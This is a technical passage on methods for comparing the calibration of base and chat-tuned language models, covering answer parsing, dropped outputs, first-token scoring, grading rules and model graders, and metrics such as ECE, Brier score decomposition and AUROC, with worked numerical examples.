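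The evaluator should therefore test both models with and without reasoning before the answer. For direct answers, starting the chat-tuned model's reply with "Answer:" works better than asking it not to reason. Nakkiran and colleagues found that some models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when asked for a single word, and excluded such replies on mathematics problems. For answers with reasoning, the base model needs solved examples that include reasoning. The evaluator also needs to sample many reasoning chains per question from both models, with the same length limit.

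Some closed models don't let users turn off reasoning. The fairest comparison is then with a base model that also reasons before answering, and the result applies only to answers given after reasoning. This comparison is still imperfect, because a model trained to reason at length may write chains of reasoning that a base model can't imitate from a few examples.

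## Extracting answers and handling outputs that ignore the format

Unless the evaluator reads option probabilities directly, a program has to extract the answer and the confidence from the model's text output. Base and chat-tuned models break the requested format in different ways, so the same program can discard most of one model's outputs and almost none of the other's. The two models' remaining outputs may then come from questions of different difficulty.

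### From raw text to a scored row

The evaluator has to decide when to stop the model, where to look for the answer and the confidence, what to try if that fails, how to grade the answer, and what to do with outputs that still lack an answer or a confidence. Kim and Kang let each model write at most 32 tokens. Their program took the text after "Guess:" as the answer and the number after "Probability:" as the confidence. If a label was missing, it used the first line that was not a label as the answer, or the first standalone number between 0 and 1 as the confidence. They counted an answer as right if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They dropped every output without an answer or a number.

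Each step can fail in a different way for the two kinds of model:

| Step | Base model | Chat-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | Continues with a new question and answers that too | Uses up the token limit on a preamble or an explanation |
| Parser | Omits the label | Puts the label in bold, or works the answer into a sentence |
| Fallback | The last number belongs to the invented question | The first number belongs to the explanation |
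| Grading | A fragment such as "John" matches a longer name | "Lima, or possibly Cusco" contains the right answer and a wrong one |
| Missing values | Gives an answer but no number | Refuses, or writes "fairly sure" instead of a number |

Fallback rules often suit only one kind of model. For grade-school mathematics problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a parser that tries three explicit answer formats and then falls back on the last standalone number. That works for a chat reply that ends with its result, but if a base model goes on to invent another problem, the last number comes from the wrong problem. To prevent this, it is safer to cut both models' outputs where a new "Question:" begins than at the first blank line, because cutting at a blank line would delete the answer from a chat reply with several paragraphs.

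Token limits also make some outputs unusable. Among Kim and Kang's chat-tuned models, the lowest share of usable outputs in any setting was 89.8%, for Ministral-3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its long answers often reached the 32-token limit before the line with the probability. The same model gave usable outputs for 999 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, so the share of unusable outputs depended on the questions as well as the model.

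Two checks can show whether the parser is distorting the results. The first is to repeat the analysis without the outputs that needed a fallback. When Kim and Kang did this, their main result hardly changed, because the fallback had supplied the confidence for only 331 of 19,604 outputs. The second is to read a sample of outputs by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a hand check of 500 responses, in which the parser extracted an answer from 98.7% and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. Of the failures, 47% gave contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were faults such as endless repetition. The paper calls these genuine model failures and gives that as a reason to exclude them from accuracy, but excluding a model's own failures makes it look more accurate than it is.

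Trained extractors can replace hand-written rules. According to *xFinder* (2024), an extractor with only half a billion parameters was right on about 97% of outputs from its test set and 93% on unfamiliar tasks. An evaluator would still need to check the extractor's accuracy separately on base-model outputs.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token avoids the need to parse generated text. But a chat-tuned model might otherwise begin with "Sure" or "I can't answer that", in which case the most likely letter is weak evidence of what it would have written.

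Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two disagree. They tested six chat-tuned models of the Llama 2 and Mistral families, compared the most likely option letter with the choice in the full reply, and averaged over ten orderings of the options. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, they found:

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
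|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Refusals explained part of the disagreement, especially on opinion surveys. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer to each one. An example in the prompt could also bias the first token. When the survey prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B Chat, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

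Extracting the written answers was also difficult. String matching identified the choice correctly in 55% of the survey replies, compared with 99% for a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled replies. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token answers, except in a Mistral model where the two already agreed.

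The problem persists in newer models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on grade-school mathematics problems, while the base model's opening probabilities were much more spread out. Forcing the chat-tuned model to open with less likely tokens hardly changed its accuracy. The 0.995 therefore measures the model's confidence in its opening, which has little to do with its answer.

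A simple remedy is to write the beginning of the reply for the model. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, opened the assistant's turn with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They measured how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter, and also the adaptive calibration error (ACE), a variant of ECE with a different way of choosing the bins. For four chat-tuned models on MMLU, the results were:

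| Model | Letter comes first, no prefix | Letter comes first, prefix | ACE, no prefix | ACE, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the prefix reduced calibration error by 0.077, which is large compared with the ECE gap of 0.100 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found between the base and chat-tuned versions of this model, though the two metrics differ. A study that reads the first token without a prefix could therefore mistake an error caused by the reading position for an effect of training. The prefix also raised Llama's accuracy from 63.1% to 68.4%, so some of the improvement in calibration may reflect better answers. Even with the prefix, Phi-4's most likely token was not a letter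 on most questions.

The form of the answer letter also matters, because many tokenizers have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two ways of reading option probabilities in base and chat-tuned models. The evaluator should use the same form for both models and check that it is the token that would naturally follow the prompt.

### How many outputs survive

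When the models have to write both an answer and a confidence, the base model usually loses more rows. Kim and Kang gave the base versions of their five models the same confidence request as the chat-tuned versions, with no solved examples. These are the shares of the 3,972 questions with a usable output; the right-hand column is calculated from their row counts:

| Model | Base version | Chat-tuned version |
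|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 11.9% | 96.6% |

The results for the base version of Ministral-3-8B are therefore based on about 470 questions, and those for its chat-tuned version on 3,837. The two Qwen base models did far better than the others, but Kim and Kang gave them a chat template, because their tokenizers include one, and gave the other three plain text. The template may have helped, or the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included more conversations. Solved examples would probably have raised the low shares, but examples with percentages can have anchoring effects.

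A strict parser can discard just as many rows from chat-tuned models. In a variant of the experiment that used a 0–100 confidence scale, Kim and Kang kept only outputs with the label "Probability:". This left 25.9% of the parsed rows for the chat-tuned Llama-3-8B, which often omitted the label, and at least 99.1% for each of the other models.

Larger models don't always follow the format better. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 chat-tuned models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer. On mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B broke the format in more than 60% of its replies. Counting those replies as wrong lowered its measured accuracy by 29 points, so nearly half of them must have contained a right answer. Dropping such replies can also give a misleading accuracy.

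### A false gap from dropped rows

Dropped rows do the most damage when format failures are more common on hard questions. Imagine two models that are equally well calibrated and differ only in how often they follow the format. A test has 500 easy questions, of which each model gets 80% right, and 500 hard ones, of which each gets 30% right. Both models state 80% confidence on every question. The chat-tuned model always follows the format. The base model does so on 80% of the easy questions but only 8% of the hard ones:

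| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned model: usable rows | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chat-tuned model: right answers | 400 | 150 | 550 (55%) |
| Base model: usable rows | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| Base model: right answers | 320 | 12 | 332 (75.5%) |

Since confidence is always 80%, ECE is the difference between 80% and accuracy. It is 0.25 for the chat-tuned model and 0.045 for the base model. The base model's ECE would also be 0.25 if all its answers were usable, so the gap of 0.205 comes from its unusable answers, even though it seems to come from post-training.

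The bias can also go the other way. If a base model answers hard questions with a short guess and easy ones with a long encyclopedic passage, the easy questions are more likely to drop out and the base model looks worse. The parse rate alone doesn't show which way the bias goes, but the evaluator can find out by comparing the chat-tuned model's accuracy on questions where the base output was usable with its accuracy on the rest. In the example, these accuracies are 75.5% and 39%, so the questions with usable base outputs were easier.

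### What each remedy changes

The simplest remedy is to compare the models only on questions where both outputs are usable. In the example, this leaves 440 questions, and both models have an ECE of 0.045. The false gap disappears, but both models look much better calibrated than they are on the full test. The result applies only to questions on which both models followed the format, and with several base models that set can become very small. The comparison is also still biased if a model tends to state a number only when it is right.

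Weighting can restore the original mix of questions. In the example, each usable easy question would count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each hard one 1/0.08 = 12.5 times, which brings the base model's accuracy back to 55% and its ECE to 0.25. This works only if the usable outputs in each group resemble the missing ones. The estimate would also be noisy here, because 40 hard questions would represent 500.

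*Worst-case bounds* need no assumption about the missing outputs. If r is the share of usable rows and E is their ECE with fixed bins, the ECE over all rows must satisfy

$$\max\bigl(0,\;rE-(1-r)\bigr)\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{all}}\;\le\;rE+(1-r)$$

because each missing row could change the total by at most its own share of the data. For the base model in the example, r = 0.44 and E = 0.045, so the true ECE lies between 0 and 0.58. That range includes the correct value of 0.25 but is too wide to be useful. With the parse rates in Kim and Kang's base check, the margin (1 − r) would be 0.029 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.881 for Ministral-3-8B. Bounds are therefore a good test of whether the missing rows could matter, and a poor substitute for getting usable outputs.

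Some evaluators instead guess at random when they cannot extract an answer. *ABCD* (2026) describes doing this for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, after trying four extraction rules in turn. Most models satisfied the first rule in over 95% of outputs, so the random guesses had little effect on their scores. For a base model with 12% usable outputs, most of the measured accuracy would come from random guesses.

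With *constrained decoding*, the software blocks every token that would break the format. All outputs are then usable, but they may be ones the model would rarely have produced. Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the stated confidence. Suppose a model begins its confidence with "1" 60% of the time and with "0" 40% of the time. After "1", only 10% of its continuations give a valid "1.0", because it usually goes on to write "1 in 3" or "100%". After "0", 90% give a valid decimal such as "0.7". Constrained decoding would produce a confidence of 1.0 in 60% of outputs. Without the constraint, only 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36) = 14% of the valid outputs would be 1.0. An evaluator can avoid this distortion by sampling without the constraint until an output is valid, but that may take many attempts and still leaves out the invalid outputs.

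The evaluator can also score a fixed set of options by the probabilities the model assigns to them. This avoids losing rows to outputs that ignore the format, but the model then chooses an answer instead of producing one. It also introduces the format uncertainty that He and colleagues describe.

Switching between scored options and written numbers can change which models look more overconfident. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) compares the two methods on tasks such as predicting people's income. With scored multiple-choice options, base models were underconfident and chat-tuned models were overconfident. When the prompt asked for a numeric probability, base models were more overconfident than chat-tuned models, which showed roughly no bias in either direction. An evaluator who scores options because the base model doesn't produce usable numbers should therefore not present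 the result as a measure of stated confidence.

For a study of stated confidence, the best first step is to improve the prompt, using the same solved examples for both models, until nearly all outputs are usable. The evaluator can then report each model's parse rate, the ECE on shared questions and the bounds. For a study of token probabilities, scoring fixed options is usually better.

### Exact match and containment

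The next step is to grade the usable answers. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer, ignoring differences such as capitalization. Containment also accepts answers that contain the reference, such as "the city of Lima" for "Lima". Exact match gives lower accuracy, and its effect on a calibration comparison depends on whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

Kim and Kang compared containment with exact match in 15 of their 20 settings, leaving out TruthfulQA because exact match accepted fewer than 5% of its answers. Switching to exact match lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387. The switch changed the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.181 when they measured token confidence after the bare question, but by only 0.005 when they measured it in the prompt that had produced the answer.

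The earlier example with average confidences of 0.87 (stated), 0.15 (token, bare question) and 0.73 (token, original prompt) explains the difference. At the two accuracies, the ECE values are:

| | Accuracy 0.49 (containment) | Accuracy 0.39 (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.24 | 0.34 |
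| Gap to the bare score | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Gap to the original-prompt score | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When accuracy falls, it moves closer to the underconfident bare score and further from the overconfident stated score, so the gap between their errors grows by twice the fall. When both scores are too high, both errors grow equally and the gap stays the same.

By the same arithmetic, a stricter rule makes an underconfident base model look better calibrated and an overconfident chat-tuned model look worse. The rule may also lower the two models' measured accuracy by different amounts, because a full sentence fails exact match more often than a bare name. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report an extreme case in which Gemma-3 27B had to find answers in a passage. It followed the requested format almost perfectly, but rule-based grading still underestimated its accuracy by 28.7 points. They attribute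 such losses largely to wordy answers that did not match the reference.

Containment can instead accept wrong answers. A reply that lists several candidates passes if one of them is right, and a base model's output that runs on into other questions may pass the same way. The evaluator should cut the output down to the extracted answer before applying the rule.

### Do model graders treat both kinds of answer alike?

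Many evaluators now ask another language model whether an answer agrees with the reference. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give a good reason to prefer this to measures of word overlap. They tested seven grading methods with eight confidence scores and had people label 450 answers. A common overlap measure was biased towards short answers, and the probability of a whole answer falls with length. Long answers therefore got low confidence scores and were more often wrongly marked incorrect, which made the confidence score look better at finding errors. Answer length alone did about as well as some real confidence scores under such measures, but it came last under model graders, which agreed best with people.

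Base–chat comparisons are especially prone to this bias because chat answers tend to be longer. Model graders reduce the problem, but there is little direct evidence on whether they make the same errors on short base answers and full chat answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It compared how people and 13 automatic graders marked nine base and chat-tuned models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. Only the largest graders agreed well with people, and even their scores for a model could be off by up to five points.

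An error of that size can change ECE by 0.05, which is half the base–chat gap for Llama 3.1 8B. One small grader, Gemma 2B, scored some models too high and others too low, so grading errors don't necessarily cancel out in a comparison. The agreement figures are averages over all nine models and don't separate base from chat answers. Thakur and colleagues gave every model five short examples and asked the chat-tuned ones to be brief, which probably made the answers more alike than usual.

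Hedging causes a clearer difference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Human graders ignored the phrases. When the researchers hedged GPT-4's right answers, the share that Llama 3 8B accepted fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. For Llama 3 70B, it fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Both graders also rejected more of the wrong answers when these were hedged. If 60% of a model's answers are right, these error rates imply the following measured accuracies:

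| Grader | Plain answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70% | 65% |

With the smaller grader, a chat-tuned model that hedges would seem far less accurate than a base model that gives the same answers plainly. If the chat-tuned model hedges only some answers, its hedges would also seem better at identifying errors than they are, because the grader marks correct answers wrong when they are hedged.

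Clear instructions for the grader may help. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat-tuned models on factual questions, using the same five-example prompt for both and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the grader. The grader was told to accept a hedged answer if it fully contained the reference and contradicted nothing, and to mark "I don't know" as "not attempted". People who checked 100 answers by hand disagreed with the grader on 1%. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be around 5%, and a single overall rate doesn't show whether the grader favours one kind of model.

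Questions marked "not attempted" need the same care as parse failures. If a chat-tuned model declines the hard questions and the evaluator drops them, that model is scored on an easier set of questions than the base model.

To check for unequal treatment, the evaluator can grade a random sample of each model's answers by hand, perhaps 200 per model, without seeing which model wrote them. Let s be the share of right answers that the automatic grader accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If it reports an accuracy of R, the corrected accuracy is

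$$A=\frac{R-f}{s-f}$$

For the hedged answers and the small grader, R = 0.338, s = 0.478 and f = 0.128, which gives the true value of 0.60. The evaluator should estimate s and f separately for each model and, to correct ECE, separately for low and high confidence as well. If the grader's errors differ clearly between the models, it is better to reduce both models' replies to bare answers before grading, as Nakkiran and colleagues did for factual questions.

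## Measuring calibration when accuracy differs

Even with the same questions, prompts and sampling settings, a base model and its chat-tuned version rarely have the same accuracy. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU tests, post-training raised accuracy in all six pairs, by 3.7 percentage points on average in plain text. ECE measures the distance between confidence and accuracy, so it changes when either does.

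### Same confidence, different ECE

Suppose two models state 80% confidence on every question. One is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 0. The other is right 60% of the time and has an ECE of 0.20, even though its stated confidence is the same.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive how accuracy affects ECE in general. Let μ₁ be a model's average confidence in its right answers and μ₀ its average confidence in its wrong ones. If the model is overconfident in every bin and both averages stay the same, raising its accuracy by d lowers its ECE by d(1 − μ₁ + μ₀). For an underconfident model, higher accuracy raises ECE instead. Answering more questions correctly therefore lowers an overconfident chat-tuned model's ECE, so a raw comparison with its base model tends to understate how much its confidence has grown.

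Yang and colleagues compared small with large models, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five datasets. Larger differences in accuracy tended to come with larger differences in ECE in favour of the more accurate model (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). They then equalized accuracy by reweighting one model's right and wrong answers and, separately, by keeping only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In a third test, both models rated the same pool of answers. At least one of these changes reversed the ECE ranking in 72% of 120 comparisons. Reversals were much rarer when accuracy differed by less than 10 points, as it does in all six of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' pairs. Yang and colleagues did not compare any base model with its chat-tuned version.

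They recommend the weighted version as the default, but it can find fault with a perfectly calibrated model. Take a strong model that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, and a weak one that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Assume that the strong model gets every question right that the weak one does:

| Comparison | ECE, strong model | ECE, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0 | 0 |
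| Strong model weighted down to 60% accuracy | 0.20 | 0 |
| Weak model weighted up to 80% accuracy | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only questions that both got right or both got wrong | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Equalizing two models' accuracy removes the more accurate model's good reason to be more confident. The result of the comparison then depends on which accuracy the evaluator chooses as the target. Equalizing is a useful check on whether a ranking depends on accuracy, but it doesn't give a corrected ECE. A model that assigns 80% confidence to its answers and gets 60% of them right is overconfident, but its ECE doesn't show whether training raised its confidence.

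### The Brier score and its three parts

For confidence c and outcome z (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the Brier score is

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how to split it. Group the answers by confidence, so that group k has confidence p_k, a share q_k of right answers and a share w_k of all answers. The average squared error in the group is

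$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when p_k = q_k, so a model gets its best score by stating the true frequency. Averaging over the groups, with weights w_k, splits the score into three parts:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

*Reliability* is the weighted average of (p_k − q_k)². It is calibration error with squares in place of ECE's absolute values, so lower is better. *Resolution* is the weighted average of (q_k − a)², where a is overall accuracy. It measures how far accuracy differs between the groups, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* is a(1 − a), so it depends only on overall accuracy. Four simple models show how the parts behave:

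| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always says 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Always says 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Says 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and is right that often | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

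The third model always states its average accuracy. Its ECE is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help to find the errors. The fourth model has the same ECE and accuracy but is far more useful. Only AUROC, resolution and the Brier score differ between the two. From the first model to the second, the Brier score rises by 0.12, of which 0.04 comes from calibration error and 0.08 from the change in accuracy.

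Raw Brier scores can therefore mislead too. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, the Brier score of the predictions rose from 0.067 to 0.115 between two experiments, while reliability stayed below 0.001 in both. Calibration had hardly changed, but the events were not equally common in the two experiments and the predictions had become less informative. According to the paper, the three parts need not add up exactly to the raw score when an evaluator bins continuous confidences.

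### What each account predicts for the parts

The split makes the two explanations of overconfidence easier to test:

| Part | Pretraining-text account, for stated confidence | Preference-tuning account, for token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Already poor in the base model, with little change later | Near zero in the base model, then clearly worse after preference fine-tuning |
| Resolution | Low throughout, because the wording follows genre and not accuracy | About the same if training only sharpens the probabilities, lower if it wipes out real differences between questions |
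| Uncertainty | No prediction | No prediction |

Neither account is about accuracy, so a change in the uncertainty term supports neither. A fall in resolution would be more serious than a rise in the reliability term, because rescaling can correct confidence levels but can't restore lost information.

### A change of scale or a loss of information

AUROC helps distinguish a change in the scale of a model's confidence from a change in how it ranks its answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers by confidence, so if ECE rises after tuning but AUROC stays the same, tuning has mostly changed the scale. A second test is to fit one temperature to each model and measure the remaining calibration error.

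Imagine a calibrated base model that has 90% confidence on half of its four-option questions and 50% on the rest, with the other three options sharing what is left equally. One tuned version has the same logits at a temperature of 0.4, which turns these values into 99.9% and 84%. Another puts 90% on every answer. All three are right 70% of the time:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | ECE after fitting | Brier score after fitting |
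|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Tuned, sharpened | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Tuned, always 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 |

Before fitting, the two tuned models have about equally high ECE. After fitting, their ECE is equally low, because the temperature lowers the constant model's confidence from 90% to 70%. Only the Brier score shows that fitting has fully restored the sharpened model but not the constant one. The error left after fitting is therefore informative only if it is measured with a score that also accounts for resolution.

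*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives the same warning. The Qwen model it tested gave more than 99% confidence on 68.9% of the English questions and was right on 65.6% of those. Rescaling with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error for both models tested, including one whose accuracy on Arabic questions was about seven points above chance. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), rescaling stated confidence with a fitted curve also reduced ECE, from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions about medical images, averaged over models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

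AUROC has two weaknesses here. First, with more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions are ranked by confidence. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 for two options, and another has 0.48 for one option and about 0.17 for each of the other three. At a temperature of 0.4, the 0.50 is unchanged and the 0.48 rises to 0.81. Second, tuning can change which questions a model gets wrong. If it corrects the easy errors and leaves the subtle ones, the remaining errors are harder to detect, and AUROC may fall even if the model's confidence in its other answers stays the same. Recomputing AUROC on only the questions where both models chose the same answer gives them the same correct and incorrect labels.

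ECE and AUROC often rank models differently. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found almost no correlation between the two metrics when confidence was inferred from hedging in the answers. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, Phi-4-reasoning had an accuracy of 91.5%, an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.578, while GPT-4.1-mini had an accuracy of 76.1%, an ECE of 0.168 and an AUROC of 0.765. Phi-4-reasoning had a lower ECE largely because it was seldom wrong, but GPT-4.1-mini's percentages were much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

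### The chosen answer or every option

On multiple-choice questions, ECE can be calculated for the chosen answer alone or for all the options. If a model puts 90% on its choice, splits the rest equally over three other options and is right 75% of the time, its ECE is 0.15 for the chosen answer and 0.075 for all four options. The second figure is lower because the excess of 0.15 on the choice and the equal total shortfall on the others add up to 0.30, which is averaged over four predictions. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, the same excess would give only 0.03. The 0.074 that OpenAI reported for post-trained GPT-4 covers all four options, so the chosen answers may have been overconfident by about 0.15.

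One advantage of scoring all options is that the uncertainty term is the same for both models. Exactly a quarter of the options are right, so the term is 0.1875, and a difference in accuracy appears in the resolution term. Scoring the chosen answer is closer to what a user sees, though.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but their token-confidence results are consistent only with scoring the chosen answer. A model that puts 100% on its choice and is right 58% of the time has a Brier score of 0.42 on chosen answers and 0.21 on all options. For chat-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which was right 58% of the time, they report 0.416. Their P(True) scores and stated percentages appear to cover every option, so switching from token confidence to either of these also changes which answers are scored. Scoring only the chosen answer also weakens what can be concluded from the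 base models' average ECE of 0.062. It guarantees that the answer letters receive at least about 62% of the probability, rather than the 75% that all-option scoring would imply.

If the token results cover chosen answers, subtracting uncertainty from the Brier score leaves reliability minus resolution. This comparison is between base models in plain text and tuned models with the chat template:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Brier score, base | Brier score, tuned | Reliability − resolution, base | Reliability − resolution, tuned |
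|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.171 | 0.201 | −0.063 | −0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.123 | 0.143 | −0.069 | −0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.171 | 0.246 | −0.048 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.114 | 0.143 | −0.038 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.197 | 0.416 | −0.053 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.142 | 0.245 | −0.055 | 0.055 |

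If reliability minus resolution is positive, the model would have had a better Brier score by always stating its average accuracy. This is true of four of the six tuned models and none of the base models. For Llama 3.1 70B, reliability minus resolution worsened by 0.047, but the raw Brier score rose by only 0.019 because higher accuracy offset more than half of the increase. Higher accuracy may also have made the ECE gaps too small. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 0.063, so by Yang and colleagues' formula the gap of 0.100 could have been as large as 0.163 at equal accuracy.

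These figures make it hard to attribute the tuned models' higher ECE to accuracy. They don't show whether tuning destroyed information, because the study reports neither reliability nor AUROC for these scores.

### When ECE falls after tuning

Oh and Hwang (2024) gave an early warning about the choice of metric in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned models from six open families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen) on five multiple-choice tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt. They computed confidence in three ways: from the summed token scores of each option's text, from the lowest token score in that text, and from the option letter. They introduced the lowest-token method because options often share most of their text, such as four masses that differ only in the exponent.

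With summed scores, ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including OLMo-7B on HellaSwag and Llama-3-8B on the humanities part of MMLU. On the same combinations, a second metric rose or barely moved. This was the *class-wise* (or static) calibration error, which bins the probabilities of each option position separately. With K positions, and B_mk as the questions on which the probability of option k falls in bin m,

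$$\mathrm{SCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{mk}|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_{mk})-\mathrm{conf}(B_{mk})\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of these questions on which option k is right. With the lowest-token method, even the class-wise error fell in four cases, by up to 6.3% for Mistral-7B on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. With option letters, it rose for every model and task. Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under "stricter analysis conditions".

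Class-wise error is stricter in that errors on different options can't cancel. Suppose a model chooses between A and B, picking each equally often and always with 70% confidence, and is right on 60% of its A answers and 80% of its B answers. Its ECE is 0, but its class-wise error is 0.10. With the same bins, class-wise error is never lower than ECE over all options, but it can be lower than ECE for the chosen answer. For the model with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, class-wise error is 0.075 if the answers don't depend on position.

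So the analysis is more different than better. Position has no meaning in a multiple-choice test, and a rise in class-wise error could come from a stronger preference for one letter or from too little probability on the unchosen options. Oh and Hwang also chose to focus on this metric after seeing that it gave consistent results. They report relative changes, which exaggerate changes in small errors (a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is +100%), and they give no accuracy figures, so higher accuracy could explain some of the falls in ECE. Their result for option letters is still credible, because He and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found higher ECE after tuning when they used option letters.

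*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for Qwen3. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions, whether confidence was measured from token probabilities, stated percentages or hedging. Higher accuracy alone can't easily explain this, because AUROC rose too. But every model had to write an explanation, an answer and a percentage in a fixed format without solved examples, which is hard for a base model. The study dropped outputs that broke the format, 17% on average across all models, and its token score averaged over the whole response, including the explanation. The result therefore reflects how usable the models' written responses were more than the probabilities of their answers.

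### Bins and small tests

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize ECE for being biased and sensitive to the choice of bins. The bias arises because the formula takes absolute values, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy in separate bins add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.045, but only about 0.008 if all the answers fall in one bin with an average confidence of 95%. With 5,000 answers, these values fall to about 0.014 and 0.002. Base models usually spread their confidence more widely than chat-tuned ones, so on a small test this bias tends to make the gap between their ECEs look smaller.

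The number of bins seems to matter less. Kim and Kang tried between 5 and 50 bins, and the better score changed with the context in 8 settings each time. Replacing ten-bin ECE with estimators that have no fixed bins changed the gap between stated and token confidence by 0.027 or less on average. These checks compared two scores from one model on 734 to 1,155 questions, so an evaluator with a smaller test should repeat them.

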